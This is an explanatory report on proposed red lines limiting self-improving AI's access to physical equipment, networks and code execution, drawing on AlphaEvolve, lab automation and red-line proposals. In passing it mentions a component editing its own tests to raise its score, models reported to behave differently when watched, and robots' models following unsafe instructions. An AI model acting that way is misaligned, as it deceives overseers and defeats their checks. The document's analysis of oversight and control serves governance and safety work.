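# Red lines on what self-improving AI may access: physical control, networks and code execution

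## What a self-improving component is and what it needs to work

A red line on self-improving AI is a prohibition, set in advance, on giving certain kinds of access to AI systems that modify themselves or build their successors. Proposed red lines mainly cover control of physical equipment, connection to networks, and freedom to run any code. A system has access to whatever people have given it the means and permission to reach or operate. Access is separate from ability, so a model may be able to write control software for a robot arm without having access to one.

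The worry behind these proposals dates back to at least 1964, when I. J. Good, an early computer scientist, wrote that the first smarter-than-human machine would set off an "intelligence explosion". *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) cites this passage in its report on an expert workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025. The report found that AI companies already use their best models to help build better ones. Some experts see this as the early stages of Good's feedback loop, while others see it as something as mundane as the move from paper to spreadsheets.

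To judge a prohibition on access, people have to know what a self-improving system needs in order to work. Forbidding a kind of access has little downside unless the system needs it, in which case the prohibition is in effect a ban on self-improvement.

### The loop

Self-improvement is a loop of four steps. A person or program proposes a change to an AI system, implements it, evaluates the result, and adopts or discards the change. The next round starts from the resulting system. Engineers have long improved software this way, but an AI system can now take some of the steps. The self-improving component is the part of the system that proposes or makes the changes. In practice, it is usually a language model together with the software that gives it instructions and collects its output. A successor is any later version, copy or helper system that the component produces or changes.

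Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tests each new release on a small version of this loop. In the test, described in *When AI builds itself*, Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and must make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and repeats. Claude Opus 4 reached an average speedup of about threefold in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns against treating these figures as real-world training speedups, because they depend on how inefficient the starting code is. People set the goal and the measure of success beforehand, and the component does not choose either.

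### Degrees of self-improvement

How far a system improves itself depends on what it changes and on how many of the four steps people still perform. This section distinguishes four cases.

The most modest kind of self-improving component is a program that rewrites its own prompts and tools. It changes the instructions the underlying model receives and the scripts the model can call, but not the model itself. Research systems of this type include the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits its own code.

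A system can also improve the code or the chips it runs on. The model again stays the same, but running it and training later models become faster or cheaper. Google has used AlphaEvolve this way in production for more than two years.

A model can also help train its successor by writing training code, producing practice tasks, filtering data or grading answers. As of December 2026, the leading developers routinely use models for all of these tasks. One participant in the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe, an employee of a frontier company, was using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand new training environments for future models, far more than he could have made alone.

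In recursive self-improvement, each improved version of a system does the next round of improving, with little or no human work. Nobody has publicly shown a system that does this. Anthropic said "We are not there yet", and OpenAI still described humans as central to AI development in figures reported in late November by *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). Such a system may not be far off, though. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that 2027 will probably bring an AI researcher so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human team working without AI.

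Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, distinguishes the automation of AI research from an intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating after automation is complete. He divides the feedback loop into three links: more capable models supply more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort yields more capable models. Any of these links can be weak. For example, if experiments need scarce computing power, many automated researchers may spend their time waiting for processors. Davidson thinks recent evidence greatly strengthens the case for the first link but only slightly strengthens the case for the second.

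There is also no clear line between AI that helps with AI development and AI that takes it over. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST, 2026) expects recursive self-improvement to arrive through compounding gains in models, tools and the software that coordinates them, with no single breakthrough to show when it began. That makes recursive self-improvement itself harder to limit, which is one reason to look at access, since access is easier to observe.

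### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve is a system in which language models rewrite programs and an automatic scorer determines which rewrites are kept. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with the system, reports that the person setting it up supplies a statement of the problem in ordinary language and an initial program, typically a naive one. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that the user typically also provides the evaluator, the code that scores each candidate.

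From there the loop runs by itself. The system builds a prompt using earlier programs from a database, and Gemini, Google's family of language models, generates modifications. The system compiles the new code, and the evaluator scores and ranks it. Only top-ranked programs that are also correct go back into the database, according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026).

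Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes improvements the system made to Google's own computing. It found a simple scheduling rule for Borg, the software that assigns computing jobs to machines in Google's data centres. The rule recovers, on average, 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources, and by May 2025 it had been in production for over a year. The system also improved a kernel, a small and heavily used routine, in the training of Gemini. It found a better way to divide a large matrix multiplication into pieces, which made the kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. (These figures imply that the kernel had accounted for only about a twentieth of training time, which is why the overall gain was small.) The system made another routine, FlashAttention, up to 32.5% faster. It also removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit, and Google built the change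 into an upcoming version of its own AI chip, the TPU.

Gemini is the model inside AlphaEvolve, so the 1% saving is self-improvement in the literal sense that the system made its own underlying model cheaper to train. It did not make that model any better at inventing the next improvement, and the process still relied on people. They wrote the evaluators, which is hard. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* describes experts who spent many months discovering the hidden constraints that would steer AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions. The circuit change had to pass a separate verification that the chip would still compute correctly. Google put the winning programs into service, and Google DeepMind considered it an advantage for this step that the scheduling rule came as code people can read.

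AlphaEvolve has since become routine infrastructure. It has optimised circuits for the next generation of TPUs, according to a daily.dev summary. Google product manager Nawalgaria announced its general availability to cloud customers in July 2026.

### How much AI research AI now does

AlphaEvolve works on problems whose solutions can be scored clearly. It is harder to tell whether AI does much of the rest of AI research, and the published figures measure quite different things.

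Anthropic reported that, as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. This figure does not show who decided that the code should be written. The typical engineer was also merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

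In July METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate how much that eightfold rise in code increased research output. Suppose coding took up a share β of a researcher's time before AI, and code output then grows by a factor of M while the rest of the job stays the same. Under the Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard economic model, the researcher's total output grows by a factor of M^β. With β = 0.5 and M = 8, that is √8, or about 2.8. The other models METR tried also gave factors above 2. These estimates assume that a line of code in 2026 is as good and as concise as a line from before 2025.

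The strongest evidence from Anthropic on research led by models is an April 2026 project in which Claude agents worked on an open problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share they closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

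The evidence is weaker for judgment. Anthropic took 129 moments at which a researcher had gone down a wrong path and asked models what to do next. A judging model preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's choice 64% of the time. On 127 moments at which the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Epoch AI, a research group, divides AI research into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5 for how far current systems automate it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee the agents, and where the computing power goes.

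METR's November 2026 assessment estimates how fast Anthropic's models are improving. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at Anthropic for over eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. They concluded that the models are probably improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 times or 3 times would not have surprised them. The estimate relies on an index of benchmark scores, which has been growing 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), or 1.4 times as fast when models from all developers are included. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can check little of this because, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October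 2026* (2026) discloses, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

Two weeks later, METR published tests of publicly available models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In one task, the models had to design new evaluations for METR to use. METR's staff considered none of these evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

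OpenAI's figures mostly measure how much its researchers use AI. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, reports that the median researcher there generated more than 50 times as much text with the company's AI tools in June 2026 as in November 2025. Emberson calculated that the value of researchers' coding-agent use at customer prices has been doubling roughly every month (*Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*). Effort can be wasted, so success rates are more informative. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided and 79% of checks on training runs, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks on inference (running a finished model).

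These figures show that AI contributes unevenly to the four steps. It does most of the implementing and much of the evaluating. It is good at making proposals when someone else has defined the goal. Humans still largely control adoption. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) states that people decide whether to "scale, pause, or deploy systems". But pressure on this step is growing. At Anthropic, human code review has become a bottleneck, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they merge.

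### What access each step needs

| Step | Access the step needs | Outside network | Physical equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose | Reading the current code, prompts or training set-up, and earlier scores | Useful for looking things up; people can copy material in beforehand | No |
| Implement | Writing to a working copy of the files | Useful for fetching software; people can copy it in beforehand | No |
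| Evaluate | Running the changed version against tests, with enough processors and time | Rarely | Only where no simulation or proof will do |
| Adopt | Permission to replace the version in use | Only if the live system is itself online | No for software; people build and install new chips |

Code execution is the only kind of access that a self-improvement loop cannot work without. Nobody can reliably tell how fast a program will run, or how well a model trained with it will perform, without running it. AlphaEvolve compiles and scores every candidate program, and without that its database would fill with plausible guesses. People could run the code by hand, as they did when they copied snippets from early chatbots into their own editors, but the loop would then move only as fast as they could copy. Anthropic found that code output per engineer stayed flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb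 in 2025, when Claude started to run code itself. The increase is what one would expect if execution helps, but models also improved in that period, so it is unclear how much of it came from execution alone.

However, the loop can work with narrow permission to run code. AlphaEvolve's language models only produce text, and a separate part of the system compiles and scores the candidate programs. That part can run each candidate for a fixed time and against a fixed set of tests in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits what the code inside can reach. The tests have to stay out of the component's reach, because a component that can edit them can raise its score without improving anything.

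A self-improving component mostly doesn't need outside connections, though they are convenient. AlphaEvolve, for example, has its problem statement, starting program and evaluator before it begins. Training a large successor takes many machines that exchange data, but they can do so on a closed internal network. The exceptions are tasks on live systems, which a sealed-off component could not do. Anthropic describes an engineer who gave Claude access to a computing cluster where an upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude found the cause in about two hours.

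Self-improving components need physical control least, even when they improve hardware. AlphaEvolve contributed to the TPU by rewriting Verilog, the language engineers use to describe circuits, and others made the chip. This could change if a component took over the manufacture of better hardware, which Toner and colleagues count as part of AI research and development, because it would then need to operate machines. Developers could forbid physical control entirely, and outside connections in most cases, without stopping the self-improvement that exists in December 2026. They could not do the same with code execution, so any workable red line on it has to separate the execution that self-improvement needs from the rest.

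## What counts as a red line, and how it differs from a threshold

A red line is a prohibition that people fix in advance and do not weigh against benefits case by case. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a 2025 appeal to governments, defines red lines as prohibitions on uses or behaviours "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances". A company that lets a model control a power station whenever the expected savings are large enough does not have a red line, though its policy may be careful.

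Some people use the term for a tripwire instead. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) defined a red line for its 25 interviewees as a limit that should trigger a big response from developers or governments. Chinese and Western scientists used the term in much the same way in a joint statement, which appears in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at Berkeley. They wanted red lines that "mandate immediate termination of an AI system", including its copies. A prohibition needs some such consequence, but a tripwire set at a point that nobody has forbidden is really a threshold.

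A threshold is a measured level of ability at which a developer must add safeguards or halt. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's definition, a "prespecified level of AI capability" at which existing safeguards no longer suffice and the company has to strengthen them. One of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Reaching this level breaks no rule, and Anthropic may keep using the model with stronger safeguards. Some thresholds are closer to red lines because they require the developer to stop. The Global Call's organisers cite OpenAI's commitment to "halt further development" of models above a critical level of offensive cyber ability, though the halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards.

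A guideline leaves the decision to whoever applies it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) advises giving an AI system only the access its task requires, and weighing the benefits of wider permissions against the risks of reduced oversight. Two careful people could follow this advice and reach different decisions. The report also sets a red line in a footnote, which rejects some deployments, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits and safeguards.

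Finally, a ban on a human use restricts the people who operate a system rather than the system itself. The EU's AI Act, for example, restricts how people may use AI to analyse surveillance video. In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (March 2025), the computer scientist Stuart Russell and eight colleagues pointed out that governments typically enforce such bans by penalising violations afterwards, but can impose design requirements on a system beforehand. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) similarly notes that developers can test for an ability before release, but regulators can act against misuse only after it happens.

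Bans on access bind people, because people grant access, and an inspector can check compliance before the system runs. The Global Call's organisers list delegating nuclear launch authority to AI as a prohibited use, although that rule is about what people give a system access to.

### Ability, access and act

A rule about an AI system can limit what the system is competent to do (an ability ban), what it can reach or operate (an access ban), or what it does (an act ban).

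The word "capability" blurs the difference between a red line and a threshold because it can refer to either an AI agent's skill or its access. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing AI agents, classifies executing code and altering an agent's permissions as capabilities, though an agent needs both skill and permission to do either. The red lines on physical control, networks and code execution concern access.

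Stix and colleagues divide access further, into affordances (the resources and opportunities in a system's surroundings) and permissions (the authorisations to use them). They also distinguish what a system can do under ideal conditions from its propensities, or what it tends to do in practice. Some experimental evidence supports treating propensities separately. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reports tests of four, including risk aversion and the tendency to give opinions without any relevant knowledge. Systems with similar abilities performed differently depending on their propensities, so measuring ability alone gives an incomplete guide to how a system will act.

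A model can violate a ban on an ability without violating a ban on network access. Suppose a model is very good at breaking into computer systems but runs on a machine with no outside connection. Under the ability ban, the developer would have to remove the skill or delete the model. The access ban would allow the model, which cannot attack anyone over a network as long as it stays isolated. However, anyone who copies it to a connected machine removes that protection.

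A weak model with full network access violates the access ban but not the ability ban. The access ban looks excessive for an ordinary system, but it makes more sense for a self-improving component, whose ability may change while its access stays the same. A successor that inherits the connection could be far more skilled than the model originally approved to use it. An ability ban would prevent this only if people noticed the improvement in time.

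The hardest case to judge is a model that has had network access for a year and never used it. It complies with a ban on using the network but violates a ban on having access to it. How reassuring its record is depends on why it did not use the connection. Its tasks may never have required one, or it may behave differently when it detects that people are watching. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* reports that participants in an expert discussion in London said advanced systems had already done the latter. In either case, the developer loses almost nothing by removing a connection that the model does not use.

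### From Asilomar to the Global Call

Most of the best-known statements on self-improvement have not been about access. The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) came out of a conference of AI researchers and others. Under Principle 22, systems designed to improve or copy themselves recursively in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or number "must be subject to strict safety and control measures". The principle does not forbid any ability, access or act, so there is no ban that human approval could lift. It also leaves the measures unspecified and covers only systems "designed to" do these things. A developer who gradually automated its research with ordinary coding assistants could argue that it had never designed such a system.

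An actual prohibition came in March 2024 from a Beijing meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which bring together Chinese and Western scientists. In its *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), IDAIS demanded that no system "be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". This covers both exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability. The next day, the scientists presented their proposal to senior Chinese officials, who were enthusiastic, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*.

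The phrase "be able to" makes this an ability ban, though not a very strict one. A developer could argue that a model without access to its own files is not able to copy itself, however competent it is, and that withholding access is therefore enough to comply. Other writers have restated the line as an act ban. Field and colleagues, in their introduction, quote it without "be able to", and the World Economic Forum article has a similar line that AI systems must not "autonomously create copies of themselves". Only the ability ban would forbid a model that could improve itself but never has.

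The Beijing ban does not apply if humans both approve and assist. A fully automated loop would therefore violate the ban even if an executive had approved the loop. The statement does not specify whether people must approve each round of changes or may approve a whole series at the start. In a fast loop, this difference could determine whether the approval is meaningful.

In *Rethinking the Redlines Against AI Existential Risks*, Zeng, Guan and colleagues call the Beijing lines "somewhat ad hoc". They propose four others, derived from a model of how an AI failure grows into a catastrophe. One would bar AI systems from changing the operating rules of infrastructure, including the internet, unless human operators authorise it. This is a conditional ban on an act, but Zeng and colleagues also expect it to keep AI systems' use of the internet within set limits.

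The Global Call followed in September 2025, at the opening of the United Nations General Assembly's high-level week. It urges governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026, and its signatories include 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, the main prize in computer science. One example of a red line offered by the organisers would prohibit developing or deploying systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". However, the appeal itself contains no specific red line on self-improvement, and the organisers say they endorse no particular lines.

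Like the Beijing version, this bans an ability unless humans approve it. It is looser, because it no longer requires human assistance and covers only significant improvements. It also fits awkwardly with the organisers' definition of a red line as something impermissible under any circumstances. The two are compatible only if the absolute ban applies to *unauthorised* self-improvement. By mid-2026 the campaign could cite six workshops and contacts with diplomats from more than twenty countries, but no agreement.

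In December 2025, 76 experts from 16 countries took part in the London discussion of the Athens Roundtable, an annual conference on AI and the law. Some of them proposed rules closer to an access ban, which would deny advanced models direct access to the hardware they run on, critical infrastructure, and large financial or cloud computing services. A model would be allowed to recommend actions in these areas but never to execute them without human intervention. The Future Society, which organised the event, notes that such proposals had notable support but not full consensus.

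### Are the access bans workable as red lines?

According to the World Economic Forum article, a good red line should be clear, with the prohibited behaviour well defined and measurable. Violations should be obviously unacceptable, meaning that they are severe harms and society clearly regards them as wrong. The line should also be universal, applying the same way across contexts, countries and times. Russell and his colleagues add that compliance should take real engineering, well beyond a simple output filter, because they want red lines to raise safety standards. They admit that some of their own examples fall short. For instance, a ban on advising people about weapons of mass destruction is hard to define because what counts as effective advice depends on what the user already knows.

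Their article does not assess bans on access. On its criteria, the three would score roughly as follows when they apply to self-improving components.

| Ban | Clarity | Obvious unacceptability | Universality | Demanding compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical control | Fair: machines have identifiable controls, but commands can pass through other software or people | High for weapons or power grids, low for a laboratory robot | Good: today's self-improvement does not need it | Low with no equipment attached, high on a shared network |
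| Network connection | Good for complete isolation, weaker once people allow exceptions | Low: many ordinary AI products are online | Fair: work on live systems needs exceptions | High |
| Running any code | Poor until someone defines what the component may run | Low: developers do this daily | Poor for a total ban, better for a ban on running code outside a sandbox | High |

How clear a red line is depends heavily on its wording. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019) proposes a legal definition of physical interaction that requires a system to be able to sense its surroundings and act on them, for instance with robotic hands. This clearly covers a robot arm with a camera, but it also seems to cover a thermostat, and it could miss a system that operates a valve without sensing anything.

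*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, describes one way to improve such definitions. Policymakers describe one case that is definitely acceptable and another that is definitely not, then study examples in between until little ambiguity remains. For networks, they might start with a machine that has no outside connection and one with unrestricted internet access. They would then have to decide whether a machine that can only download approved software from an internal server is acceptable.

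Access bans do worst on the criterion of obvious unacceptability, and better drafting will not fix that. Access is a precondition for harm but is usually harmless in itself, and most people would not be shocked to learn that an AI system is online. An access ban can meet the criterion when the thing being accessed is dangerous enough, as with nuclear launch authority. For networks and code execution, supporters have to argue from what a self-improving component might later do with the access, which is a harder case to make to the public.

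### Where does self-improvement begin?

The main objection to simply forbidding self-improvement is that nobody can say where it starts. Participants in the London discussion pointed out that AI companies already use AI to train and improve other AI systems, and that self-improvement is continuous, so any limit would be arbitrary. A commenter on *Global Call for AI Red Lines Signed by Nobel Laureates*, the campaign's announcement on the forum LessWrong, asked whether the line should cover only fully autonomous self-improvement. The commenter noted that a company could then have a person rubber-stamp the AI's decisions and might lose very little speed.

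Many of the 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed in August and September 2025 had similar doubts. Field and colleagues had invited 182 people, and those who accepted were not a random sample. The interviewees were split on whether red lines for automated AI research were a good idea, and even supporters saw problems. One said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger it is meant to prevent. A benchmark score, for example, is easy to check but may not match how dangerous a system is. Another thought that reaching a forbidden level of automation might be "not that big of a deal", in which case the ban would have blocked useful progress. Five clearly preferred transparency, such as mandatory reporting on how far companies have automated their research.

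The Global Call's phrase "significantly improving" identifies the right concern but is so vague that it gives an enforcer nothing to measure. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds the same defect in "meaningful uplift", a phrase common in rules on biological weapons.

A ban on access avoids part of this difficulty. Stix and colleagues argue that researchers do not agree on which abilities could lead to a loss of human control, what those abilities consist of, or at what level they become dangerous. People can limit a system's access without settling these questions. For example, an inspector can check whether a system has an internet connection without deciding whether a faster training routine it wrote counts as self-improvement.

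An exchange under the LessWrong announcement illustrates the same point. One commenter objected that a ban on self-replication would cover evolutionary algorithms, harmless programs in which candidate solutions copy themselves with variations. Another replied that copying inside such a program is quite different from releasing software that spreads across the internet. Both involve replication, but they differ mostly in what the copies can reach.

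The ban still has to specify which systems it covers. If every coding assistant at an AI company counts as a self-improving component, the ban reaches most of the company's work. For physical control, regulators can define "self-improving component" broadly, since including a harmless assistant by mistake would disrupt little work. A broad definition would be more disruptive for networks, and for code execution it would stop much of the company's research.

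## Physical control

A system has physical control when it can move or switch equipment, such as a robot arm, a pump or a circuit breaker, without a person deciding each time. The system does not have to sense its surroundings. A thermostat meets this definition, but the ban would not cover it because it is not self-improving.

Control comes in four grades, depending on who decides and what can stop a bad decision.

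| Grade | Who decides on each action | What can stop a bad action |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | An operator, who also carries it out | The operator ignores the advice |
| Action after approval | A person, after which the system acts | The person refuses |
| Action within fixed hardware limits | The system | A limit the system cannot change, such as an interlock that keeps a valve from opening too far |
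| Action without limits | The system | Somebody notices in time and cuts it off |

Physical control begins at the third grade, but some people want a stricter line. In the personal essay *Embodied AI is the red line we cannot cross*, Butler (2025) proposes a treaty that would keep AI out of vehicles, aircraft and robot bodies, and bar it from administering or even accessing infrastructure such as power grids. This would rule out much of the first grade too, because an AI can hardly give useful advice about a grid without readings from it. Butler worries that people could not stop a superintelligent system with a body from replicating, but the treaty would apply to all AI, including much narrower systems that already run machines.

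### Google's data-centre cooling

Google's cooling systems went from the first grade to roughly the third in about four years. By 2014 an engineer, Jim Gao, had built a neural network that predicted a data centre's energy efficiency from 19 variables, such as computing load and weather, and suggested changes. Joe Kava, the head of Google's data centres, said, "I still want our engineers to review the recommendations" (Miller, 2014, *Google Using Machine Learning to Boost Data Center Efficiency*).

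In 2016 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported that an improved version of its system had cut the energy used for cooling in a live data centre by 40%. That reduced the site's total overhead, the energy not used for computing, by 15%. Additional networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour to check that the recommendations would keep the plant within its operating constraints. The system still only made recommendations, which operators vetted and carried out.

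By August 2018 the AI was directly controlling the cooling in several data centres. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how it worked. Every five minutes the AI, which ran in the cloud, took readings from thousands of sensors and predicted how different settings would affect energy use. It discarded actions it had low confidence in, checked the rest against constraints the operators had defined, and sent its choice to the data centre. A local control system there checked the instructions against its own constraints before carrying them out. If the AI violated a constraint, control switched automatically to a neutral state. Operators could also take over at any time, which returned the plant to conventional rules.

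When direct control began, the system used 12% less energy per unit of cooling than before AI control, and nine months later it used about 30% less. The reported saving from advice was larger, at 40%, but the figures come from different tests and measures, so they do not show whether advice or direct control saved more. Google had also deliberately kept the AI within narrow limits, which gave up some of the energy savings. Direct control more clearly saved labour. Operators had complained that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and they asked whether they could have the savings without the work.

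A red line against physical control would have allowed the 2014 and 2016 systems and forbidden the 2018 one. Requiring approval for each action would have been a poor compromise, because a decision every five minutes would mean 288 approvals a day. A line between the third and fourth grades might have allowed the 2018 system, but only on a generous reading. People could change that system's limits, and Google planned to widen them as the technology matured. A series of sensible extensions could bring such a system close to the fourth grade without anyone deciding that it should, so a line between those grades has to specify who may change the limits.

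Gamble and Gao reported that the system was operating safely, so a ban would have increased energy use and labour without preventing any known harm. But this is a weak argument for giving a self-improving component the same controls. Although the cooling AI improved as its training data grew, it chose settings for cooling equipment and did not redesign itself. Operators could predict its actions far more easily than those of a general-purpose model that writes its own tools.

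### Infrastructure and nuclear weapons

Governments have been most cautious about equipment that can kill people when it fails. In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies from seven countries, including the US, issued guidance on operational technology, the systems that control physical processes such as water treatment and traffic signals. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) advises that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. The main reason is that a model can give a plausible but false answer and an operator may act on it.

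This is narrower than a ban on physical control, since a language model that adjusts the speed of a conveyor belt may not be making a safety decision. The agencies advise plant owners only to "limit" AI control in general where no human is in the loop, and they warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them. They prefer that owners send data out of the control network for the AI to analyse, without giving the AI lasting access back in, which would keep most systems at the first grade. They also advise owners to set thresholds at which a plant returns to conventional automation. All of this is a guideline rather than a red line, because it is voluntary and leaves owners to weigh the benefits.

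States have come closer to prohibiting AI control of nuclear weapons. When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Dawn reported that an official Chinese summary echoed the point. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Biden's national security adviser said that the two countries had never made this statement before. He did not think anyone was about to give AI control of nuclear weapons, and presented the statement as a basic principle to build on. He said he had no assurances that the incoming Trump administration would keep to it.

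The statement shows that rivals can agree to limit AI's physical control when the equipment is dangerous enough and neither side has to give anything up. However, it is a weak red line, because it includes no way to verify compliance and covers the decision to use the weapons but not the advice a president might base that decision on. If a president ordered a launch because an AI wrongly reported an incoming attack, the decision would still formally be under human control.

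### Laboratories in 2026

The review *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes laboratories as one of the clearest demonstrations of language models affecting the physical world, because they already have instruments, protocols and measurements. It also warns that a highly integrated laboratory may be mechanically narrow. At the A-Lab in Berkeley, robots and AI run materials experiments through the night at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher, but a jammed rack or a spill can halt everything until a graduate student logs in remotely to fix it (Sisson, 2026, *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*).

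In November, *Self-Building Labs* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presented a system, based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, that goes further because it also sets up the laboratory. Given a scientific goal and photographs of the room, the system builds a simulation of the laboratory and works out which skills it lacks. It develops these skills in the simulation and then, if the user approves, by trial and error on real robots. Procedures that work become scripts, which can run without the model unless something unexpected happens.

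In the main experiment the system made quantum dots, tiny semiconductor crystals that emit light. It issued 236 commands to a liquid-handling robot, then directed a robot arm through 19 stages of moving, sealing and loading the plate of samples. A person had approved the plan. Whether one approval counts as "deciding each time" depends on how closely the actions follow what the person approved. The liquid-handling commands were in a frozen file, and the equipment's gateway would reject any altered version. But the arm used cameras and force sensors to adjust its grip and placement as it went. No person decided on those movements, so this part of the experiment belongs to the third grade, with speed limits, automatic stops on unexpected contact and a separate stop control for people.

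Bai and colleagues argue that such limits must not rely on the model refusing unsafe instructions, and they cite tests on real robots in which GPT-6 Astra and other models followed such instructions. The agents also work too fast for a person to inspect them continuously. This undermines traditional laboratory safety, which, as *Safe-SDL* (2026) points out, assumes that someone is present to judge and intervene.

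The system is still quite limited. Its larger set-ups, in which robots carry samples between workstations and floors, exist only in simulation. Some devices failed without reporting an error, so the agent could not detect the failures. On another platform, an operator had to help the agent determine the right needle depth.

Even so, this system is an awkward case for a ban. Writing and keeping its own tools is the most modest kind of self-improvement, and Bai and colleagues have not yet measured whether successive rounds make the system better. Most self-improvement does not require physical equipment, but this system learns partly by handling it. People could keep the model away from the robots by running the finished scripts themselves, but the system would then lose the practice on real hardware that it needed for tasks requiring millimetre precision.

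### Power, parts and people

An AI that manages the power and cooling of its own computers has physical control, and it is less suited to having that control than most systems. Cutting the power is one of the last ways to stop a system that ignores other commands. Power and cooling also determine how many processors can run, so a self-improving component that controls them could influence how much computing it has for improving itself. Google's cooling AI may have helped to cool the machines it ran on, but it could not widen its own limits. Developers lose little by giving this job to a separate system that has no part in self-improvement and keeping the power switches under human control.

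An AI that designs parts for a factory does not have physical control if a person decides whether to make them. AlphaEvolve's change to Google's AI chip would be allowed because people decided to build it. The self-building laboratory did exercise physical control when it designed a holder for sample vials, printed it on a 3D printer, lifted it off with a robot arm and pressed it into place. Orders to an online factory that makes whatever customers send it are harder to classify. The AI doesn't move any machines there, but if nobody at the factory considers whether to make the part, the order works as a command to the equipment, and the ban should treat it as one.

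The definition is hardest to apply to an AI whose instructions people follow. An experiment by OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks shows how this can begin innocently. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes how GPT-5 designed mixtures for making a protein and Ginkgo's robots tested them, cutting the cost by 40%. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (Smith, Wong and colleagues) reports that software checked every design against a fixed format specifying the available reagents and permitted volumes, so GPT-5 could not order anything else. But it kept suggesting new reagents in its notebook entries, so the staff asked it to rank its suggestions, bought those they could find commercially and added them to the list. People also prepared and loaded the materials. The staff had good reasons to help and could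 have declined. Still, the model's reach grew because people acted on its advice, and the checking software would not have registered this as a breach.

A person who would carry out any of an AI system's instructions is not a safeguard. The system then has the third or fourth grade of control, with a delay that is useful mainly if someone else is watching. It is harder to judge a person who has complied every time so far, because the record looks the same whether that person checked each instruction and found it sound or stopped checking months ago.

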